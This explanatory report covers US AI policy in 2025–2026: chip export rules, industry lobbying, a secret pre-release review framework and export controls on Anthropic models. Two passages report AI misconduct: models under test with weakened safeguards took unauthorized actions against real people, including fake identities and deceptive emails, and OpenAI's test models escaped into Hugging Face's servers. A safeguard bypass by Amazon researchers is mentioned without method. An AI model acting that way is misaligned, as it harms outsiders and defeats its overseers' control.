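BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies could ship advanced AI chips fairly freely to 18 close allies and partners. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred from receiving them. Most other countries could each import up to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips over three years, unless the buyer or its government obtained special terms.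 The rule also required companies to get a license to export the weights of the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights.

Nvidia objected the same day. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret, and argued that it would weaken American companies without making the country safer. Oracle warned that the rule would hand most of the world's chip market to Chinese suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the administration had rushed out a major change days before a transition, without real consultation. In February Microsoft's Smith asked Trump to revise the rule, because it put friendly countries such as Poland, Switzerland and India in the middle group and gave their businesses a reason to look for a more dependable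 supplier.

These objections were serious, because a customer planning a data center needs to know that it can buy chips for years, and a cap gives it a motive to try Chinese ones. But BIS feared that Chinese companies would get the chips through third countries or rent them there. Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 and wanted parts of it tightened, including the exemption for small orders, which smugglers could exploit by splitting a large order into several small ones.

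BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. It told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, much as Nvidia and Microsoft had argued.

BIS dropped this rule within four months, although a finished rule is supposed to be harder to undo than an order. It could do so because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the procedures that govern other rules. The same exemption had let BIS put the rule into force without first publishing a proposal. The repeal also removed the requirement for model weights, although the companies had complained mainly about chips. That requirement would have been the first American export control on AI model weights, and it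 came with security conditions for storing them abroad.

### Pressure or the president's own views

Sacks may only have told Trump what he already believed. Trump opposed most AI regulation before anyone called him, as he had shown by revoking the 2023 order. Arnold & Porter (2026) described the June 2026 order as a notable departure from that record. One source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", and aides told WIRED that he was perhaps the biggest obstacle to reviving the order. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration was still reluctant to regulate AI.

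That explains why the order was so mild, but not what happened between May 20 and June 2. Trump disliked regulation throughout, yet his staff invited guests to a signing, he refused to sign, and then he signed almost the same text. Sacks called just before the refusal, and Trump's public remarks about China repeated the argument Sacks had reportedly made. The only important change was to the provision companies had complained about most. According to WIRED, Trump approved the order once he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days.

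Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly due to chief executives who could not attend the signing at short notice. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) names Altman, Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Their absence might explain why Trump canceled the ceremony, but it does not explain the shorter review, and he later signed with no guests present.

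The evidence best supports the limited claim that pressure delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the review by 60 days. Trump's own views made him easy to persuade, and fear of cyberattacks led him to return to the order anyway. Tech leaders had also advised on the draft for weeks before Sacks called. They may have had more influence then, when officials were choosing between voluntary and compulsory review, but those conversations are less well documented.

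The case for industry influence is weaker for the chip diffusion rule, because Trump had other possible reasons to drop it. The rule came from Biden, and Trump was in Saudi Arabia promoting American technology on the day BIS announced it would abandon the rule. Nvidia announced a large chip sale to a Saudi company that same day. But Trump did not oppose all chip controls. A month earlier, his officials had told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed for that market. The requirement cost the company billions of dollars. Nvidia's interests matched the president's foreign policy on the diffusion rule but not on the H20, where the company at first failed to get its way.

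### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

AI developers spent little on lobbying until recently. In federal disclosures, OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. The industry spent far more on the 2026 elections.

Most of the money supporting lighter regulation went through Leading the Future, a super PAC, or committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give directly to candidates. It told NOTUS (2026) that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Federal filings for 2025 showed only $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). That total included $12.5 million each from the firm's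 founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Part of the gap may be money held by an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology companies' political spending, later counted $80.8 million raised by the network's super PACs and $37.6 million spent.

By late June, groups favoring stricter safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by opposing groups such as Leading the Future, according to Fortune (2026). The largest of the safety groups, Public First Action, had received $20 million from Anthropic.

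| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican House primaries in Texas and North Carolina, March | $500,000 or more in each from Leading the Future | All three of its candidates won |
| Illinois 8th district, primary | $1.14 million for Melissa Bean | Won |
| Illinois 2nd district, primary | $1.43 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Lost |
| New York 12th district, primary | $4.16 million for Alex Bores and $2.86 million against him, through May | Lost |
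| Iowa 3rd district, November | $146,751 given directly to Zach Nunn by AI companies and executives | Lost |

Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports the March results. The Illinois figures come from Guardrails Alliance (2026), an advocacy group that also added up the New York spending. Citation Needed reported Nunn's defeat.

Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and by late June his race was the only one in which the two camps had fought each other. Fortune wrote that neither side had won the contest and that AI companies had got very little for their money across 35 elections. The wins are weaker evidence of influence than they seem, because Leading the Future could choose candidates who were already ahead, and the three seats it helped fill in March were safely Republican. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*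 (2026) found in July that no candidate was clearly winning or losing because of AI.

None of these contests could directly change an executive order, since the president was not on the ballot. The donors were trying to influence Congress, where Leading the Future wanted a single national framework for AI. Their money may still have affected the White House, because a president whose party needs donors has a reason to listen to them. The Washington Post noted that Musk, Sacks and the major AI companies could be central to Republican fundraising. But the donors disagreed about the May order, and OpenAI supported it while the company's president was paying for campaigns against stricter rules.

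## Voluntary government testing before release

The June 2026 order invited developers to show the government their most capable models before release, which the largest developers had already agreed to do. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in August 2024, and the government announced similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI four weeks before Trump signed the order. The order added a classified test of hacking ability and a review period of up to 30 days, and it gave officials a say in who gets a model first. Officials say they finished the review framework on time, but they have refused to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell how many models have gone through it or whether the reviews made any of them safer.

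### The testing agreements

The AI Safety Institute signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic while the 2023 order was in force. The institute became CAISI in June 2025 and has since renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI on May 5, 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change for a White House that had favored rapid innovation without guardrails.

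Under these agreements, a developer gives CAISI a model before its public release, and CAISI can keep testing it afterward. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a model refuses to plan an attack on a power grid, testers can't tell whether it is able to plan one. Someone who stole the model or bypassed its safeguards could use that ability if it exists. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

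CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. That is about two a month if the count starts with the 2024 agreements. NIST credited the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements", but its announcement gave no examples and did not separate tests before release from those after.

CAISI cannot block or delay a release, or compel a developer to hand over a model or fix a fault. If its testers found that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, they could warn the company and other agencies, but the company could still release the model. Stopping the release would take an agency with its own authority to act, such as BIS, which used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

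Testing a model without its safeguards can also do harm. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it gave the models internet access and disabled some of their safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). A government that tests such models has to isolate them as carefully as their developers should.

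### Section 3 step by step

Section 3 of the June 2026 order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Homeland Security Department's cyber defense agency until August 1 to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI. Under the text published by the White House, a developer with a powerful new model could then take these steps:

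1. The developer asks the government whether the model, which may still be in development, is a "covered frontier model". Officials measure its cyber abilities with the classified benchmark.
2. The NSA director decides whether the model is above the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cyber defense agency.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the company's secrets, keep the model secure and guard against misuse by insiders.
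4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The last step is meant to give defenders a head start. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can help both the hospital and anyone who wants to attack it, so it matters who gets it first. Section 2 directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, including covered models where appropriate.

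The benchmark replaces the 2023 order's computing thresholds with a test of what a model can do, as Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* noted. Such a test can catch small, efficient models that a computing threshold misses, but the cutoff is secret, so a developer cannot know whether its model will cross it without asking the government. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside section 3, though CAISI could still examine it under the separate agreements.

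Section 3 sets no passing mark and prescribes no response to a bad result. The developer does not have to fix a weakness or wait until officials are satisfied before releasing the model. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, permit or preclearance for a new model.

Developers may still have reasons to take part. The law firm Morrison Foerster suggested in a note to clients, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, that by taking part a company could influence the choice of trusted partners and build credibility with national security agencies. Within days of the signing, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI Will Let The US Government Review Its AI Models Before Release* that OpenAI would comply.

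Most of the rest of the order concerns the government's own cyber defenses and the prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers. The order also created the clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House announced as GOLD EAGLE on July 14, twelve days after the deadline. The clearinghouse relies on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Congress had let those protections lapse for about six weeks in 2025, and they were due to expire again on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed them. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework, quotes a senior official's remark at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

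### A framework finished in private

On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". The official would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. "Just because things are unclassified," the official said, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The statement about the framework left open whether the classified benchmark due on the same day was ready.

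Accounts differ on who had seen the text by then. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on August 4 that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports could be right if the companies had seen an early draft but not the finished version.

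*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that later that day, officials went over the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Nolan also listed Google and wrote that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. Officials told the companies that the text would stay private but that the White House would hold a public event about it later in August, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

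Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and only those with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define either of those terms. Open models, which anyone can download, are excluded, and the text rules out using the framework to restrict them after release. Officials from several agencies take part in each review, so no single office is in charge. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, although the order refers to models "under development".

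The reported definition seems broader than the order's because it mentions national security risks in general, not only cyber abilities, but also narrower because it leaves out open models, which the order does not exclude. The day after the meeting with companies, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering adding open models.

During a review, the framework requires high-security storage, detailed logs of who uses the model, and limits on employees' access. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would cover a company's internal use of its unreleased models, which many proposals for AI rules have not covered. But the order calls for protection against insiders when the government has a model, so the limits may apply only to government employees, and a one-sentence published clarification could settle the question.

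### The lawsuit over the text

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued them on September 1. The request also covered the companies taking part and the legal authority for the reviews, according to the group's page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

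The two sides reached an agreement on the request in September, but on October 30 the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, sent a list of 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list.

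| Withheld records | Date | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", seven pages | July 31, 2026 | National security; a 2015 cybersecurity law; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, seven pages | May 24, 2026 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners had clearance to use a covered model before release, 46 pages | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

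The national security exemption covers classified information, but in August the White House official described the framework as unclassified. It is unclear whether officials have classified it since. The government identified the draft order as its only record on the legal authority for the reviews, so which statute authorizes them, if any, also remains secret. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold these records.

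The framework is dated a day before the deadline, which supports the official's claim that the agencies met it. The date does not show whether the framework has the features the order called for, including protection for developers' trade secrets and a way to choose trusted partners. The public does not have the seven-page text to check for these, so it has to rely on an anonymous official and the document's title.

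Outsiders also cannot judge what happens under the framework, because its terms are secret. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, it could compare OpenAI's conduct with the company's published safety framework. Outsiders could not make or refute a similar accusation here. If a developer gave the government ten days with a model, for example, they could not tell whether that broke the terms or went beyond what the terms required. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares this with banking, where auditors outside a bank have to understand how regulators define a violation. Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee a program whose terms it has not seen, that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and that a company left out cannot learn why.

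Some of the secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold, and customer lists are valuable to competitors. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had criticized the 90-day review, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none "to hide how the program works". Protect Democracy likewise says it is not asking for the benchmark or the threshold. Officials have also defended the secrecy by saying that the document is still evolving. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the framework was complete by August 1, and agencies regularly publish drafts and revise them later.

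### Which models the government reviewed

Public evidence shows government involvement with three releases in June and July 2026, all before the agencies finished the framework.

| Model | What the government did | How long it took | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Imposed export controls after release, then worked with Anthropic on security | 18 days, June 12 to 30 | Stronger security before the models returned |
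| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Saw the plans and the models' capabilities in advance, then asked for a limited launch | 13 days from limited to general release, June 26 to July 9 | A small group of approved partners got the model first |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received access before release | Unknown | Unknown |

Only Google's case looks much like the review the order describes, and Forlini reported little about it beyond Google's July 21 statement that the government had received access. The government restricted Anthropic's models after their release, using a power unrelated to section 3.

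The best evidence for later models is the list of withheld messages. On September 17, almost seven weeks after the date on the framework, officials were still telling developers which partners they had cleared. The list, as Bot Mutiny describes it, does not identify the models, so several messages may concern the same one. A model may also have gone through review without appearing in any public account. For instance, OpenAI released a new model, Astra, around the beginning of September, which is not in the table but may still have been reviewed.

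The messages also give some idea of how developers and the government jointly choose partners. The government said it withheld them because the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the national cyber director's office. Developers apparently propose their own customers, and officials decide which of them may have the model early.

Giving the White House a customer list for approval is a real change in conduct and more intrusive than letting CAISI run tests, but the order may not be the main cause. The earliest message dates from June 25, five weeks before the agencies finished the framework and less than two weeks after BIS had forced Anthropic's models off the market. A developer that saw this had a strong reason to cooperate with or without an order. The dates also fit Semafor's expectation that the framework would mirror evaluations already under way.

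It is harder to say whether the reviews reduced any risk. Anthropic strengthened its security, but it did so under export controls, so the reviews may not have been the reason. A limited launch of GPT-5.6 may have given some defenders 13 days to find and patch flaws before attackers could use the model. That would be useful, but nobody outside the program knows who those defenders were or what they fixed.

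OpenAI handled an accident of its own more openly. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By late August, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on what went wrong, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the models' activity. Protect Democracy points out that the people now working on that problem cannot find out whether the government tests for it.

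### The charge of "de facto licensing"

Critics on the left and the right argue that the government now licenses frontier models without admitting it. Adam Conner makes the most detailed case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to a license. But within a month, officials had taken Anthropic's models off the market, asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and then cleared it for a broad launch. Other developers could see what might happen if they refused, so he considers the program voluntary "in name only".

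Conner mainly fears that a president could abuse the process, for example by making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats the same access, or by delaying one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family had invested. Conner has no evidence that either has happened, but the present secrecy makes it unlikely that anyone would find out. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review.

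Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, reached a similar conclusion, telling Nolan that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public would not learn the criteria, the partners or the reasoning behind any result. Lawyers writing on Mondaq expected participation to be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk damage to its reputation and national security scrutiny.

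The administration denies licensing or overseeing models. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House wrote on social media that it was not conducting AI model oversight because such overreach "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Officials can also cite the licensing clause in section 3(c).

The export controls of June 12 probably did not contradict that clause as a matter of law, though Conner considers them a stark contradiction of it. Section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws, including the one BIS used. The clause therefore protects developers much less than it appears to, because an official who wants to stop a release can look for authority in other laws.

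The administration is right that the order's text does not create a licensing requirement. A licensing law makes a company apply before it acts, lets an official refuse, and punishes anyone who proceeds without approval, and section 3 does none of this. But developers can still feel pressure to comply, as critics say, if they believe BIS might act against them, and that was a reasonable belief after June 12. In one respect the informal arrangement is worse for companies than a license, because licensing laws usually include published criteria and a way to appeal.

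The dispute would be easier to settle if a leading developer declined a review, released a covered model anyway and suffered no consequences. That may already have happened, but outsiders would not know because the government keeps both the participants and the covered models secret.

### Smaller and open-source developers

Smaller companies complain instead that their largest competitors have read the rules and they have not. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its discussions. Forlini's sources said that some smaller companies did attend the August 4 meeting, along with Nvidia, whose chief executive is a prominent supporter of open models. But companies that were not invited had no other way to learn the terms.

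On September 9, more than two dozen organizations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. The signers ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which had opposed Biden's reporting rule. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions for security reasons, but argued that sharing the rest only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and help them capture the process. Stan (2026) also concluded, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that secrecy favors established firms.

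Leaving open models out of the framework could help or hurt their developers. They avoid a delay of up to 30 days, which might help them catch up with the leaders. But some of them told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, and companies that work with open models were unsure whether they could submit one. The framework also does not cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most, such as those from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, though a voluntary American review would have had little influence over those companies anyway.

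Foreign governments are in a similar position to the smaller companies. Axios could not establish whether any might qualify as trusted partners (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In October, when the text was still unpublished, Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Britain's institute depends on such access for its tests, so a secret restriction could reduce how much independent testing a model gets.

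The choice of trusted partners may favor large firms more than the secrecy does. If officials pick the partners from developers' customer lists, early access goes to organizations that already buy from the leading companies. A bank chosen as a partner could start repairing its software weeks before a competitor that uses an open model. Publishing the seven pages would let the competitor see how the system works, but the competitor would still have to become a leading developer's customer to be chosen.

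## Immediate pressure: export controls and federal purchasing

The review scheme in the June 2026 order does not let officials stop a release. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law against two Anthropic models already on sale, and the company withdrew them within hours. None of the AI orders since 2019 had changed a developer's conduct that fast. The administration also used its power as a customer in 2026, when the Defense Department tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused, and the dispute was still in court in late November.

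### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, especially against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for cyber defense. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

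Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards, and the government learned of it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials called Anthropic on Friday, June 12. A source close to the company said the officials gave no details and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m.

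It told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. That included the company's foreign employees in the United States who were not permanent residents. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

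Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The company complied under protest, arguing that applying the same standard to its competitors would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Lutnick had used an is-informed letter, a BIS notice to one named company that it now needs a license for certain exports. BIS sends such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, and often follows them with a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

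### How Anthropic got its models back

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | General public | A small group of cyber defense partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | More than 100 approved US companies and agencies |
| From July 1 | General public | Approved US organizations; talks continued about other partners |

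Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5. He wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that he could change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

A third letter, on June 30, withdrew the controls. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists the three commitments from Anthropic that the letter recorded: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for reimposing them and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

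Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a longer list of commitments. The company would let the government test important new models and their safeguards before a broad release, assign staff to work beside the testers, set aside computing power for government research, and join the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had created. Anthropic described these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so the letter can account for only some of them. The company also had another reason to improve relations with the administration. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that open hostility could interfere with the sale.

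Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable 5 and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. This is the clearest example so far of federal action leading an AI developer to add a specific safeguard.

It is much less clear that the safeguard made anyone safer. Anthropic repeated the Amazon test on less capable models, including its own older ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they found the same software flaws. If so, an attacker could already have done the same work with another model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. But administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. They have not published evidence for this, and Anthropic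 is an interested party. Anthropic also reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing body, had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did. While the models were off, the defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems had to do without it for two weeks or longer.

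### Is using a model online an export?

Export-control law covers goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, make or use something. Lutnick's letter cited two sources of authority, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the BIS regulations lets the agency require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

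The regulation was an odd basis for a worldwide ban. It would support requiring a license for a customer with ties to Chinese intelligence, but the letter also covered people without such ties, like a nurse in Norway.

A more basic problem is that someone who uses Fable 5 online never receives it. The user sends a request, the model runs on a server, and an answer comes back, while the weights stay where they were. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But there has to be a "release" of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* thought that treating a model's answer as a release was a considerable stretch. The main reasons to doubt it are these:

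- In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.
- The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers can read, and excludes object code, the version a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the first from the second, and BIS still does not count sharing object code as a release.
- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026.
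- In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power.

Commerce has some arguments on its side. A foreign laboratory can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign companies of this. Access to a model may therefore give away some of its abilities even if nobody sees the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also suggested that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build, say, a controlled hacking tool. That theory would cover dangerous answers, but the letter restricted all use of both models. To defend such a broad ban, Commerce would have had to show that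 Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

Rozenshtein considered the legal framework "facially plausible". The authority was strongest for the model weights, which are plainly technology and which some of Anthropic's foreign employees work with directly. But the administration had made its position harder to defend in 2025 by dropping the BIS rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

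Other statutes would not have worked much better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, has been applied to some cloud services. But Congress has barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a language model's output.

### A letter without a review

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same weakness, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the license requirement lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as the provision on emerging technologies calls for before Commerce identifies a technology for control.

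Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, answered part of this at a House hearing in July, where he said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but an is-informed letter does not need their approval. His answer is reasonable for a letter based on the military intelligence regulation, but it does not explain how Commerce could also rely on the emerging technology provision without following that provision's procedure.

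Kessler would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He told the committee that the government makes its own assessments of risk and that CAISI does this work for Commerce. If CAISI assessed the flaw before June 12, Commerce has not published the result.

The only known lawsuit against the letter came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada. The legal technology company had built its product on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export-control and emergency statutes (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it was asking for. Anthropic had stronger grounds to sue and more to lose,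 but it negotiated. A company whose main product is off the market can't easily wait for a judge, so an agency with a doubtful legal theory may never have to defend it in court.

### Security or retaliation

The letter's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). Officials said in interviews that they also acted because Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused, having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable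 at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

Both versions may be partly true. Officials seem to have asked Anthropic to take the model down before discussing the details, while Anthropic wanted to see the evidence first. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an official said that the administration "tried to get Anthropic to pause" and failed.

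Critics suspected a different motive. Three months earlier, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a risk to national security after a dispute over contract terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls and wrote that each passing day proved he had been right to throw the company out of his building "forever". The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. CEPA, a think tank, objected that officials had used a tool meant for foreign adversaries to disable a model the government had reviewed before launch, while the administration was fighting the model's developer in court.

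The evidence for retaliation is suggestive but incomplete. Hegseth did not write the letter, and Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, which would be a short punishment. Officials also asked OpenAI to restrict a comparable model less than two weeks later, although they made a request rather than threatening prosecution, as they had with Anthropic. The simplest explanation is that officials already distrusted Anthropic and used compulsion sooner than they would have with another company. Nobody outside the government can test this, because Commerce has not said what standard it applied.

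CEPA's point about the earlier review also matters for the voluntary testing scheme. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before release, but this did not protect the company afterward. Officials need some way to act on flaws found later, because no test can find every workaround. But a developer deciding whether to submit its next model will notice that cooperating gave Anthropic no assurance.

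### The request to OpenAI

When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, the White House cybersecurity and science offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the release with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested the model.

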